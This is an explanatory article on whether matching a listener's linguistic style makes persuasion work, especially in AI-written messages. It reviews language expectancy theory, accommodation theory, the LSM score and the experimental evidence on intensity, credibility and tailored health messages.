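# Language expectancy theory and style matching in AI-written persuasion: does matching a listener's style persuade?

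## What does it mean for a message to match a listener's style?

Style matching means adapting the wording of a message to a listener or reader without changing its claims or reasons. People often do it in ordinary conversation without noticing. Researchers in communication and artificial intelligence have asked whether software can be designed to do it, and whether the resulting messages persuade. Much of the interest goes back to language expectancy theory, in which the communication scholars Michael Burgoon and Gerald Miller argued that persuasion depends partly on how a message's wording compares with what the audience expects.

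Suppose a public health agency wants a fifteen-year-old to eat less meat. It could send this text:

> We ask you to choose a lunch without meat tomorrow. The production of beef requires far more land than the production of beans.

Or it could send this one:

> maybe skip the meat at lunch tmrw? beef takes up wayyy more land than beans

Both texts make the same request and give the same reason, so they have the same content. Their style is their word choice, sentence form, spelling, punctuation and tone. *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities* (2023) makes the same distinction between how people communicate and what they communicate.

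A register is the variety of language that suits a situation. The first text is in a formal register, the second in a chatty one. Unlike style, which can belong to a person, register depends on the occasion, so the same teenager writes differently to friends than in a job application. Function words are short grammatical words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, that reflect style more than topic. The first text has "of" twice and "you" once, and the second has neither, though both are about beef and beans. To measure how similarly two people write, researchers usually count these words.

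*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) draws on the social science literature to define persuasion as communication intended to change people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour without coercing them. A persuasive message has a structure as well as content and style. Putting the sentence about land before the request would change only the structure.

The meat example is close to a real experiment. Erasmus University Rotterdam's trial registration, *Linguistically Tailored Health Messages to Encourage Plant-Based Food Choices in Adolescents*, describes neutral messages without emotive language, non-standard syntax or emojis. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, then rewrote them to match each participant's word choice, syntax, emoji use and positive or negative tone. Computer scientists call this text style transfer. It is one form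 of tailoring, which also includes changing the content to suit a person. Chatbots do something similar without being told to. *Generative Confidants* (2026) reproduces a chat in which a user began with "lol thank you" and the AI opened its reply with "LOL".

### How the idea entered AI research

Duerr and Gloor (2021), two researchers at the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, made an early and explicit proposal to build style matching into persuasive software. In *Persuasive Natural Language Generation*, they reviewed 77 articles, mostly from psychology and computer science, to work out what a program that writes persuasive text would need. They sorted 49 features into four categories: benevolence (offering the reader something of value), logical argumentation, trustworthiness and "linguistic appropriacy". They listed fourteen features under linguistic appropriacy, which they tied to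 Burgoon and Miller's language expectancy theory. The paper sometimes calls it "language expectation theory".

| Feature | What it refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifiers | Words that intensify or express certainty | "extremely" |
| Connectivity | Explicit comparative links | "more than" |
| Downtoners | Words that weaken a claim or voice doubt | "slightly" |
| Emphatics | Reflexive pronouns | "myself" |
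| Evidence words | Words that signal approval or disapproval | "according to" |
| Familiarity | How easily an adult recognises a word | "dog" over "cortex" |
| Hypernymy | How specific or abstract a word is | "machine" for "car" |
| Imagability | How readily a word calls up an image | "hammer" over "quantum" |
| Indefinite pronouns | Pronouns with no specific referent | "all" |
| Lexical overlap | Repetition of words across sentences | the same noun twice |
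| Meaningfulness | How many other words a word is related to | "people" over "abbess" |
| Open-ended questions | Questions that soften a message | "What else can I help you with?" |
| Temporal cohesion | Keeping to one tense | present throughout |
| Word frequency | How common the words are | everyday or rare words |

This is an odd list of features for matching a listener's style. Familiar words and repeated nouns make a text easier for nearly everyone, and Duerr and Gloor note that high lexical overlap improves comprehension. That is a reason to use these features with every reader, but not a guide to writing differently for two readers. Amplifiers and downtoners can also change the claim itself. For example, "Beef takes slightly more land than beans" makes a different claim from either text above, and that claim is false.

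Duerr and Gloor propose personalizing messages using a reader's "stylome", a measurable profile of how that person uses language. A system would use this profile to meet the reader's expectations, which would make the message congruent with the reader and therefore persuasive. They ran no experiment on any of these steps. The two works they cite for the stylome are about personality. One infers it from social media posts, and the other tests political advertisements tailored to it. Neither shows that readers are more easily persuaded by prose like their own. Duerr and Gloor acknowledged that they could not guarantee the framework would succeed, and they expected a human writer to edit and send whatever the software suggested.

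For their next study, *What Makes a Message Persuasive?*, Duerr, Lange and Gloor (2021) interviewed nine writers while each revised an email, either a loan application or a request for promotion, to make it more persuasive. No recipient judged the revised emails, so the study did not fill the gap. But the interviews did reveal the weak point of the stylome idea, which is that a profile of the recipient's writing shows how the recipient writes but not whether to match it. One writer, a private investigator, could not decide whether to write casually, as the recipient had done, or to adopt a banker's tone.

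### Three meanings of "match"

The investigator's problem arises because "matching the reader" can mean at least three things, and the 2021 proposal runs them together.

Wording is *expected* when it is what this listener anticipates from this speaker in this situation. Language expectancy theory uses this sense, which depends on the speaker as much as on the listener. Wording is *similar* when it resembles the way the listener writes, which can be judged from a sample of the listener's text, whoever the speaker is. Wording is *better* when almost any reader would find it clearer or more pleasant, regardless of the speaker or listener.

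The stylome proposal mistakenly treats wording similar to the reader's own as wording the reader expects. A teenager's chat history shows how that teenager writes to friends. It doesn't show how the teenager expects a health agency to write, which is probably very different. If the agency sends the "wayyy more land" text, the wording may be very similar to the teenager's own but quite unexpected from that sender. The formal text would be less similar but more expected. The surprise of the informal text could help or hurt persuasion, since the theory allows for surprises that audiences like.

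The designers of Health4Me, a healthy-living programme for adolescents, had young people review its text messages, and *Striking the right balance* records their comments. One message about taking a break from screens began "Hey you, yes you!" One reviewer called the opening "a little cringey", and the designers replaced it with "Hi" and the recipient's name. Another reviewer thought the message was good as it was. Two comments are little evidence, and the opening was an adult's idea of friendly informality, not a copy of anyone's writing, but the example illustrates what can go wrong when an institution tries to sound young.

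Wording can also be similar to a listener's own without being better. In *A Match Made in Language* (2026), 191 Dutch adolescents donated their WhatsApp conversations and then judged pairs of health messages, some closer to their own style than others. They consistently preferred simple and positive wording, but the evidence that they preferred similar wording was inconclusive. If a reader writes long, gloomy sentences, a program designed to match style would send the same kind back, unlike one designed to write good prose. If a reader already writes simply and cheerfully, both programs would produce much the same text, and an experimenter who saw it succeed could not tell whether the similarity or the good prose was responsible.

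### Three outcomes that studies measure

"Persuasive" is just as ambiguous. Some studies ask people to rate how convincing or relevant a message was, or how much they liked the sender. Others measure attitude change, such as a shift in someone's view of eating meat, by comparing people's views before and after the message or with the views of people who did not receive it. A few measure behaviour, such as what the person ate for lunch.

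A message could earn better ratings without changing what people choose. A teenager may find chatty text friendlier but still think the same about beef and order the burger. *The Effect of AI-based Linguistically Tailored Health Messages on Plant-Based Lunch Choices* reports something like this in the Rotterdam trial, which followed 587 adolescents over two weeks. Those who received messages in their own style chose plant-based lunches about as often as those who received neutral versions, but in the second week they rated the messages as more relevant and liked the source more. The ratings result came from exploratory analyses, so it deserves less weight than the finding on lunches.

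Researchers disagree about how well ratings can stand in for the other outcomes. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) relied on ratings in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, and they describe the dispute. Several studies have found that people who rate a message as persuasive also tend to be persuaded by it. Critics reply that this pattern reflects differences between readers rather than between messages. Easy-going readers may rate every message highly and change their views a little each time, while sceptics do neither. Ratings and opinion change will then be correlated across readers, even if the chatty text gets the higher average rating and the formal text changes opinions more on average. In support of using ratings, Carrella and colleagues cite a study in which the vaping-prevention advertisements that people perceived as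 more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping much later.

Effects on attitudes are also an unreliable guide to effects on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which AI models talked with UK adults about real petitions. The conversations raised both support for the petitions and the number of people who signed, but the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. The strategy of supplying information about the issue changed attitudes most but produced the fewest signatures.

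Fifteen points and eight points are too few to rule out a modest link. Older evidence is more encouraging, though thin. Tappin and Hewitt (2024), in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, looked for studies that had tested the same messages both in a survey, which measures attitudes, beliefs or intentions, and in the field. They found only a handful. Their best guess for the correlation between a message's effects in a survey and in a real campaign is 0.5 (pessimistically 0.2, optimistically 0.8), and they call the evidence for it severely limited. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI's advantage over professional fundraisers in changing attitudes carried over to real charitable giving. A gain in attitudes is therefore some evidence of a gain in behaviour, but it does not replace measuring behaviour,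 and a gain in ratings is weaker evidence still.

### What a fair test needs

A test of style matching has to hold the content constant, which is difficult. Even the two texts about meat differ slightly in content, since "maybe" turns a request into a suggestion. Language models introduce larger changes. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a nutrition chatbot had a stock reply for users who asked it to analyze too short a period, saying that it needed at least three days of data. A model told to rephrase this reply without adding information wrote that the chatbot needed time "to get into the swing of things", which reads as if the chatbot needed time to adjust. A person or a second program therefore has to compare the versions for changes in meaning.

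The same project shows why the choice of comparison matters. When 20 people compared stock replies with rephrased ones, they preferred the rephrased version about 65% of the time, even though the rephrasing was not tailored to any particular reader. If a study had compared matched messages only with the stock originals, researchers could easily have attributed that preference to matching. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) stress in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* that an experiment on two forms of a message measures the difference between them, not how persuasive either one is. The measured effect of matching therefore depends on which message the matched one is compared with.

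Write *q* for whatever the rewriting adds for any reader, and *m* for what the fit with this particular reader adds. If the effects simply add up, then:

- matched message minus neutral original = *q* + *m*
- matched message minus a message matched to somebody else = *m*

The second comparison works best as a swap, in which Anna and Ben each receive the text written for the other. Each text then counts once as matched and once as mismatched, so its general quality cancels out. Comparing against a neutral original shows whether rewriting helped at all, but it cannot isolate *m*.

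Good studies often meet only one of the two requirements. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) comes close to an ideal test. Its 240 participants ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and ranked them again. For half the participants, the AI adapted its tone, punctuation, reply length and hedging to their personality. The evidence and the order of argument were the same for everyone, and two other language models checked the transcripts to confirm that coverage of the evidence had stayed the same. Adapting the style had no reliable effect on people's decisions. But the AI's style was based on a personality questionnaire rather than on participants' own writing, and the comparison was a deliberately flat tone. If the adapted style had been more persuasive, the reason might have been that lively text is more persuasive than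 flat text.

Carrella and colleagues showed each participant some political advertisements that suited their personality and some that did not. The advertisements came from a pool of 1,552 that had run on Facebook, and the two sets differed in content as well as wording.

Neither design can test the effect of expected wording. To do that, an experimenter has to change the speaker and keep the text the same, for instance by sending "maybe skip the meat at lunch tmrw?" once from a classmate and once from the health agency. Carrella and colleagues removed the advertisers' names, so their readers had no particular speaker to have expectations about.

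## What does language expectancy theory predict, and has it held up?

Language expectancy theory grew out of experiments that attributed the same wording to different speakers. AURA Lab's *Language Expectancy Theory*, a university summary, traces the idea to Brooks's 1970 work on what audiences expect a particular speaker to say. Michael Burgoon, Stephen Jones and Diane Stewart extended it in 1975 with three experiments on how forcefully audiences expect a speaker to talk. Burgoon and Gerald Miller set out the theory in seventeen propositions in a 1985 chapter, and Burgoon, Denning and Roberts restated it in a 2002 persuasion handbook.

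Most tests of the theory concern language intensity, which is how far from neutral the wording shows the speaker to be. "Appalling" is more intense than "bad". According to *Three Language Variables in Communication Research* (Bradac, Bowers and Courtright, 1979), most researchers took this definition from a 1963 paper by John Waite Bowers but applied it in very different ways. One experiment compared "very bad" with "bad" and "poor". Another compared "always" with "sometimes", which changes the claim as well as its intensity.

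### The main propositions

Language expectancy theory holds that people learn from their culture how different kinds of speaker ought to talk, and apply those norms to each message. Their expectations depend on the speaker (status, credibility, sex), the relationship between speaker and listener, and the situation, such as whether it is private or formal. Together these factors set a range of acceptable wording, which Burgoon called a bandwidth.

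Wording outside the range an audience expects is an expectancy violation. The violation is positive if the audience likes the wording better than what it expected, and negative if it likes it less. *Impact of Behavioral Intention on Effectiveness of Message Features* (Buller, Borland and Burgoon, 1998) describes two ways to produce a positive violation. A speaker the audience already regards well can do better than expected, or a speaker it regards badly can come closer to accepted norms than expected. Either one moves people towards the speaker's position. After a negative violation, people stay where they are or move away from the speaker's position, and persuasion researchers call that move away a boomerang effect.

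Credible speakers have a wider bandwidth, meaning that audiences accept a wider range of language from them. An audience gives a respected expert the benefit of the doubt, so the expert can plead, warn or scold and still seem to be acting out of concern. Speakers who have little credibility, or are unsure how much they have, should use restrained wording.

The theory predicts that listeners who are already anxious about something unrelated to the message will respond better to mild language, because intense language adds to their agitation. In the second of the 1975 experiments, frightened people did change their attitudes most after a mildly worded message. Carmichael and Cronkhite had found in 1965 that intense language worked badly on people they had deliberately frustrated. The theory also predicts that speakers under stress will choose milder words, and that people find it stressful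 to break their own habits of speech.

The remaining propositions deal with successive messages. If a voter hears a rebuttal before the argument it answers, the rebuttal creates an expectation of how the opponent will sound. The voter should resist an opponent who sounds as expected, but resist less if the opponent sounds different. Mild attacks should therefore work better than intense ones against a voter who has heard a rebuttal. The theory also predicts that a good surprise in a speaker's first message makes the second more persuasive, while a bad surprise makes it less so. Early evidence on advance rebuttals conflicted. Burgoon and Chase (1973) found that a rebuttal protected people best when it was as intense as the moderate attack that followed, while Chase and Kelly (1976) found that a mild rebuttal generally protected them best.

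### One appeal from two speakers

Consider a forceful health appeal and a mild version of it:

> High blood pressure is a vicious killer. You must get yours checked this week.

> High blood pressure is a cause of death. Please get yours checked this week.

A woman might hear either version from the doctor who has treated her family for years or from a stranger selling blood-pressure monitors at her door. The theory predicts a different result for each of the four combinations of version and speaker.

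| Speaker | Forceful version | Mild version |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted doctor | Positive violation: she takes it as a sign of concern and books a check | About what she expected: it persuades her, but less |
| Unknown salesman | Negative violation: she finds him pushy and does nothing, or decides against a check | Better than she expected of a salesman: it persuades her somewhat |

The theory predicts that switching from the mild version to the forceful one will make the doctor more persuasive and the salesman less persuasive. If forceful wording were simply better, it would help both speakers about equally. An experiment therefore needs to test both speakers with both versions. Averaging the results over the two speakers can hide the effects, because the doctor's gain and the salesman's loss can cancel out.

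Accounts of the theory differ on why the doctor succeeds. AURA Lab says that audiences expect a physician urging vaccination to be forceful, but also that the strong wording comes across as a positive violation. These can't both be right, since wording that people expect is not a violation. In the 1975 version, audiences expect intense language from credible speakers, so the forceful doctor meets the norm and the mild doctor falls short of it. Buller and colleagues reason instead that intense language is unusual in health campaigns, and that audiences welcome it from a credible sender. Both explanations predict a positive *D*, so only measuring what people expected could decide between them.

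### Early experiments on intense language

Bradac and colleagues concluded in 1979 that three experiments strongly supported the prediction about credibility. In each, credible speakers arguing against the audience's existing view changed more minds with intense language than with mild language. Bradac and colleagues acknowledged that Bowers's 1963 experiment did not fit the prediction.

That support looks weaker on inspection. Two of the three experiments, by Miller and Lobe (1967) and by Miller and Basehart (1969), used opinionated language, which passes judgement on people who agree or disagree, as in "Only a fool would oppose this plan." Hamilton (1987), in *The Mediated Impact of Language Intensity on Attitude Change*, objected that such a sentence does more than use stronger words, because it adds a claim about the audience.

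The other experiment was the third of those Burgoon, Jones and Stewart published in 1975. Hamilton reprinted its average attitude scores, for 99 people in four groups. A higher score means the message worked better.

| Speaker's credibility | Mild language | Intense language |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3.77 | 3.24 |
| Low | 3.30 | 3.31 |

Here *D* is 3.24 − 3.77, or −0.53, and *S* is 3.31 − 3.30, or 0.01. The credible speaker did worst with intense language, the opposite of the prediction, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Burgoon and his co-authors had relied on another measure, the range of positions each person found acceptable, which did show the predicted pattern. Accepting a wider range of positions may be a step towards persuasion, but it is not attitude change. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect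 in either direction.

Hamilton found no boomerang effect either. Average attitudes moved towards the message in all eight conditions of the 1975 experiment on speakers' sex and in all four conditions of the experiment on credibility. Audiences in the credibility experiment also didn't think worse of the speakers who had supposedly broken the norms. They rated mild speakers as more competent and composed, whatever the speakers' credibility.

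Other early experiments tested whether intense language is more persuasive in general. For five of them, Hamilton calculated the correlation between language intensity and attitude change, leaving out people whom the experimenters had frightened or frustrated. The correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.08. Opposite effects for credible and less credible speakers could not have cancelled out to produce such low correlations, because most of these experiments held the speaker's credibility constant.

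In Hamilton's own experiment, 287 students in Hawaii read an article in favour of selling heroin legally to addicts. Some read that the author was an assistant director of the US Drug Enforcement Agency with a doctorate from Berkeley, and others that the author was a former addict at a community college. The author was named either "John" or "Joan", and the wording was either intense or mild. About one word in four differed between the intense and mild versions. For example, "shockingly impure" in one was "less than pure" in the other. The experiment varied intensity much more than earlier ones had, yet the correlation between intensity and attitude change was only 0.02, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations between the two versions. Pooled research on other choices of message form typically finds correlations of about 0.10, which is also small.

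Hamilton proposed that intensity affects persuasion indirectly, through a series of weak effects. Intense wording made the article seem more intense (a correlation of 0.38), an article that seemed more intense also seemed clearer (0.55), a clearer article made its author seem more competent (0.68), and an author who seemed more competent was more persuasive (0.34). Multiplying the four correlations gives about 0.05. Intense wording also made the author seem less trustworthy.

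The experiment is weaker evidence against the theory than Hamilton suggested. When the author was a man, credibility and intensity combined as the theory predicts. Hamilton attributed this to chance because the pattern did not appear for the female author and because readers had not rated authors lower for breaking the supposed norms. That judgement is reasonable but unproven, and a defender of the theory could answer that norms differ for women. The experiment also did not isolate style, because several of the word swaps, such as "many" for "some", changed what the article claimed. Still, if stronger words and stronger claims together moved attitudes so little, stronger words alone would probably have little effect on this topic.

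### Male and female speakers

The first of the 1975 experiments, with 144 people, found that men persuaded better with intense language and women with mild language. *Friendly or Unfriendly Persuasion* (Burgoon, Dillard and Doran, 1983) extended this from single words to whole strategies. Men who used friendly strategies instead of aggressive ones were less persuasive, and so were women who used aggressive strategies instead of friendly ones. The study also found that people expected clearly different things of men and women, whether the person judging was a man or a woman.

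Tests have not always supported the prediction. Hamilton's students showed no such difference between John and Joan. Bostrom and colleagues had earlier compared speakers who swore, which violated what people then expected of women more severely. Women who swore changed more minds than men who used sexual swear words. Bradac and colleagues called this result anomalous and noted that the experiment had not compared women who swore with women who did not.

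Even where the difference appeared, it depended on what Americans of the 1970s and early 1980s thought proper for men and women. Bradac and colleagues described the finding at the time as almost certainly tied to "transitory social circumstances". They suggested that the speaker's power might be what mattered, with sex serving as a proxy for it. The general theory is only that expectations matter, whatever they are, so a change in norms would not refute it. But a designer who wants to know how forcefully a woman should write to a particular audience today would have to ask that audience rather than rely on the 1983 paper.

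### Sun-safety messages sent to parents

The best evidence that intense language persuades comes from a field experiment on sun protection in southern Arizona. Between March and August, Buller, Burgoon and colleagues mailed newsletters and brochures to parents of children aged five to eleven, and interviewed them by telephone before and after. The intense messages called skin cancer a "grotesque" growth, while the milder ones called it "unusual". Some messages also stated their conclusion outright, while others gave the facts and left parents to draw it. In their first analysis, published in 1996, they found that intense messages led to more sun protection and more plans for it, especially when the conclusion was explicit.

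The 1998 paper reanalyzed data from 768 of these parents, grouping them by their plans before the campaign. Most (546) already intended to protect both themselves and their children better, and intense language generally worked better for them. When the conclusion was explicit, for example, their own summer protection rose by 1.96 points on the study's scale after intense messages and 1.29 after mild ones.

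The results were different for the 73 parents who had no such plans. Among those who received an explicit conclusion, plans for protecting their children the next winter rose by 9.45 points after mild wording but 1.93 after intense wording. These averages come from groups of 20 and 15 parents, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The gap had disappeared by a follow-up interview in February.

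Buller and colleagues explained the gap with reactance theory, which holds that people resist a message when they feel it threatens their freedom to choose. Inconsistencies in reactance research prompted *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 sets of results on health messages from 10,658 participants. The reactance explanation comes from outside language expectancy theory. Buller's team had predicted a positive violation for parents in general, and all the parents heard from the same credible sender, a university cancer centre working with schools and pediatricians.

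The design also leaves the central prediction untested. The experiment had no untrustworthy sender for comparison, so it can estimate *D* but not *S*. The researchers assumed that parents would find intense language surprising in a health newsletter, and did not report asking them. Vivid writing may simply hold readers' attention, whoever sends it. Some of the vivid sentences were also more informative. In the intense version, treating skin cancer meant "cutting or burning" tumours from the skin, while in the mild version it meant only "removing" them.

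### Complexity and online reviews

Later researchers applied the theory to features other than intensity. Averbeck's dissertation, *Expanding Language Expectancy Theory*, tested messages about screening for sexually transmitted diseases. The messages used simple or difficult words, expressed simple or complex meanings, came from a doctor or a peer, and stressed preventing harm or promoting health. For readers who tend not to think in abstract terms, simple words and simple meanings with a focus on prevention worked best. In a related experiment that varied sentence structure, simple words in simple sentences also worked better for readers who think concretely. The explanation in both cases was that simple language helps these readers take in new information. That explanation doesn't require expectations, so the results are at least as good evidence for the benefit of easily understood wording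 as for the benefit of expected wording.

Online reviews better isolate the effect of language, because readers usually have only the text by which to judge the reviewer. For *Credibility of Anonymous Online Product Reviews*, Jensen, Averbeck and colleagues (2013) wrote favourable digital camera reviews modelled on real ones. Readers found reviewers more credible when they mentioned drawbacks as well as advantages, and less credible when they wrote very emotionally. Readers also thought better of the camera when they found the reviewer credible. The researchers interpreted the drawbacks as a positive violation of expectations and the strong emotion as a negative one. Only the result on emotion bears on style, because mentioning drawbacks is a matter of content.

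Whether emotional language hurts a review seems to depend on the product. The American Marketing Association's *In Love with Your New Blender?* (2020) reports five laboratory experiments and two field studies of 100,000 real reviews. Enthusiasm such as "I love my new blender!" made readers less favourable towards practical products like blenders and microwaves, but it did not backfire for music or films. Readers do not expect strong feelings about a blender, and the researchers found that mistrust explained the effect. If emotional language were simply bad writing, it should have backfired for films too. This comes closer to testing the theory than the sun-safety result does, because the kind of wording stayed the same while the expectation changed.

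### The charge of circularity

A common objection is that no result could count against the theory. Researchers can wait to see whether a forceful message persuades before calling it a positive or negative violation, in which case the label restates the result without explaining it.

Several of the findings above show how easily this can happen. A supporter of the theory could say that the audience enjoyed the surprise when women who swore changed more minds than men did, and that the surprise was a bad one for the parents without plans who disliked a forceful newsletter. In the 1983 experiment, the friendly men were nicer than people expected men to be, which sounds like a positive violation, yet the paper classed their friendliness as a negative one. These men were less persuasive, as the researchers had predicted, so the result was a fair success for them. But the general theory doesn't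 imply that unexpected friendliness is worse than expected aggression.

Hamilton raised a version of this objection to the 1975 paper, questioning why anyone should believe a norm had been broken if audiences neither thought less of the speaker nor moved away from the message. *An empirical test of the relationship between expectations, language intensity, and gender* (1992), a thesis later accepted by Burgoon's own university, Arizona, disputed that expectations explained the intensity findings.

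Researchers can answer this objection by establishing the expectation separately from the outcome. O'Keefe (2003) argued that researchers should define the versions of a message by features of the text itself, and treat people's reactions as possible steps between the text and its effect. On that approach, "intense" would describe the words on the page, and researchers would measure whether those words surprised anyone. In the blood-pressure example, a researcher would first ask one group how they expect a doctor and a salesman to talk. A second group would say whether they find the forceful version better or worse than the expected style. A third group would then receive the appeals and report whether they plan to get a check. The theory would fail if wording that the second group found better than expected did not persuade the third.

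Both of the earlier groups are needed to close the loophole. We can know that a doctor's words are unexpected without knowing whether patients will welcome them, and AURA Lab notes that the theory offers little guidance on the point at which a welcome surprise becomes unwelcome.

The 1983 experimenters partly addressed this by checking what people expected of men and women. Judee Burgoon, who developed a related theory about expectations in personal interaction, worked with Le Poire on a study that created the expectations instead. In *Effects of Communication Expectancies, Actual Communication, and Expectancy Disconfirmation*, they gave participants good or bad expectations of a partner before the two met, so they did not have to infer those expectations from how the meeting went.

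A third approach is to find situations where expectations already differ. Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible*, ran twelve studies of customer reviews. People usually expect positive reviews, and participants found reviewers who wrote negative ones less credible. But when participants did not expect praise, as with reviews of a driver's licence office or a new brand, a negative review did not make the reviewer less credible. Together with the blender studies, this is good evidence that people judge a message against what they expected to read.

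Kim and Goodman's study supports only the general idea, because it varied whether the reviewer liked the product, which is content, and measured how credible the reviewer seemed, which is not attitude change. Neither set of studies shows that a trusted speaker gains by using intense words. That claim assumes that people expect different language from credible and less credible sources. Decades later, the dissertation *Expectations, influence and evaluations* examines whether they do.

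### Expected wording and the listener's own wording

Language expectancy theory predicts that a welcome surprise will persuade more than wording that merely meets expectations. According to the summary in First Look's *Expectancy Violations Theory*, Judee Burgoon's related theory similarly holds that people whose company others find rewarding can become more persuasive by doing something unexpected, provided that the meaning of the act is ambiguous.

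Advertising offers some evidence that surprise can help. The American Marketing Association's *The Element of Surprise* (2023) introduces a study of syntactic surprise, which is how unusual the arrangement of words in a sentence is. The researchers made small grammatical changes to a fashion brand's Facebook and Instagram advertisements. According to the Keller Center's *Surprising Syntax Sells*, advertisements with a middling amount of surprise drew the most interaction. Interaction is not attitude change, however, and the surprise here is relative to ordinary English, not to what people expect of the brand. The result also depends on how large the surprise is, whereas language expectancy theory puts more weight on whether the audience likes it.

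The theory's seventeen propositions don't include advice to write like the listener. Similarity enters the theory as part of the relationship between speaker and listener, because people expect different language from someone like themselves than from a stranger or a superior. In the 1983 experiment, both women and men expected women to use friendly strategies and men to use aggressive ones, so their expectations depended on the speaker's sex and not their own. A profile of the listener's prose, like the one Duerr and Gloor proposed, would not capture these expectations. Writing like the listener can still match what the listener expects when the two people are alike, as with classmates who text each other.

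## Does resembling the listener persuade when people address people?

Classmates who text each other often end up writing alike. In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Howard Giles studied the same habit in speech after noticing that people shift their accents towards those of the people they talk to. His explanation grew into communication accommodation theory, which concerns resemblance between two people rather than what one expects of the other. It therefore gives designers a better argument for copying a reader's style than language expectancy theory does.

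Accommodation is speakers' tendency to shift their language towards or away from their listener's. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of firm's feedbacks on user-generated content's linguistic style matching*, describe three strategies. In convergence, a speaker becomes more like the listener in accent, speed, pauses or smiles. In divergence, the speaker becomes less like the listener, and in maintenance, changes nothing. A doctor from Glasgow who softens her accent for a patient from London is converging. If the patient jokes about Scots and the doctor broadens her accent again, she is diverging.

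People match each other's way of speaking to win approval, reduce social distance and make conversation run smoothly. They do this largely automatically, but the degree varies with gender, power and attraction, according to Doyle, Yurovsky and Frank in *A robust framework for estimating linguistic alignment in Twitter conversations*. To illustrate the effect of power, *Mimicry is Presidential* (Romero, Swaab and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of Larry King's television interviews, in which King matched the voices of his high-status guests, while his lower-status guests matched his.

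People can converge and diverge in the same exchange. Shin and Doyle, in *Alignment, Acceptance, and Rejection of Group Identities in Online Political Discourse*, examined Twitter conversations between hostile political groups. The users diverged on the pronouns that mark group membership but converged on other kinds of word.

The theory covers how people adjust their speech and what listeners think of them for it. It doesn't imply that a patient who likes a doctor's accent will also accept her view of statins. Researchers have proposed several ways that a listener's opinion of a speaker could lead to agreement.

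### Four routes from resemblance to persuasion

The simplest proposal is that resemblance persuades through liking. People tend to like those who resemble them, and they find it harder to refuse someone they like. For this to work, the resemblance has to make the listener like the speaker more, and that liking has to make the listener more willing to accept the claim.

Shared identity is a narrower idea. Slang or an accent can mark the speaker as a member of the listener's group, and people may trust their own group more. This effect depends on features that listeners notice, so copying a teenager's "wayyy" should matter more than matching how often the teenager uses prepositions. It should also fail when the listener knows the speaker is an outsider, such as a health agency.

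Resemblance might also make a message easier to read. Romero and colleagues point to research on processing fluency, which is how easy it feels to take something in. People judge trivia statements truer when they have seen them before, and remember rhymed phrases better than unrhymed ones. Readers may likewise find familiar sentence patterns easier to read and mistake that ease for truth. This effect would not depend on how they feel about the writer. But writers can often make a message easier to read by writing more clearly, without matching the reader's style.

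Lastly, matching may make the listener feel understood. A speaker has to pay attention to pick up another person's phrasing, so matching may be a sign that the speaker has grasped the listener's point of view. This makes sense in a conversation, but a campaign leaflet printed before the reader said anything can't show that anyone was listening.

Research on status suggests the opposite of all four. If lower-status people do most of the matching, a speaker who matches may look like a follower, and an audience looking for authority may think less of them.

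### The LSM score

Most research on written resemblance uses the language style matching score, or LSM score. Ireland et al. (2011) counted nine categories of function word: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns, articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs, negations and quantifiers. For each category, a program works out what percentage of each person's words belong to it. If *a* and *b* are the two percentages, the score for the category is

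1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

The published formula adds 0.0001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The overall score is the average over the categories and runs from 0 to 1, where a higher score means greater similarity.

If 6% of Anna's words and 8% of Ben's are articles, the difference is 2, the sum is 14, and the score is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. Dividing by the sum makes the same gap lower the score more in a rare category. If 1% of Anna's words and 3% of Ben's are negations, the gap is again two percentage points, but the score is 0.50.

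Ireland et al. applied the formula to four-minute speed dates between American students. They published excerpts from two dates, which had LSM scores of 0.77 and 0.54, along with the rates for three categories. The category scores below follow from those rates.

| Category | Rates, higher-scoring pair | Score | Rates, lower-scoring pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 10.53% and 12.96% | 0.90 | 15.09% and 10.00% | 0.80 |
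| Auxiliary verbs | 10.53% and 11.11% | 0.97 | 15.09% and 7.50% | 0.66 |
| Negations | 1.75% and 1.85% | 0.97 | 1.89% and 0% | 0.00 |

The higher-scoring pair compared home towns in Iowa and New Jersey, and both wanted to meet again. The lower-scoring pair had an awkward exchange about football, and at least one of them didn't want to meet again.

### What distorts the score

The zero in the table shows how much a single word can change the score in a short text. The woman's negation rate of 1.89% comes from saying "no" once in the excerpt, in 53 words. If the man had also said "no" once in his 40 or so words, the category score would have risen from 0 to 0.86, and an average over nine categories would have risen by almost 0.10. The score is more reliable for whole speed dates, in which each person spoke about 429 words on average, and much less reliable for a text message or a short advertisement.

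Short texts also produce false matches. Neither of the two texts about eating less meat contains a negation or an auxiliary verb, so there is nothing to compare, but the formula gives both categories a perfect score of 1. Careful researchers leave such categories out.

Shared register also raises the LSM score. Two strangers who each write a formal complaint to an airline will use articles and prepositions at similar rates, even though neither has adapted to the other. In a seminar on measuring alignment, Noble (2018) points out more generally that the score ignores how each speaker normally talks, so it doesn't distinguish people who become alike from people who were already alike.

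Topic has a similar effect, though counting only function words reduces it. This method leaves out words like "gearbox", but topic also affects which function words people use. Two people describing their weekends will both often say "I" and "we", and two people explaining how a gearbox works will both often say "the".

The score is also the same whether Anna moved towards Ben's style or Ben moved towards hers, and a theory of persuasion has to distinguish the two cases.

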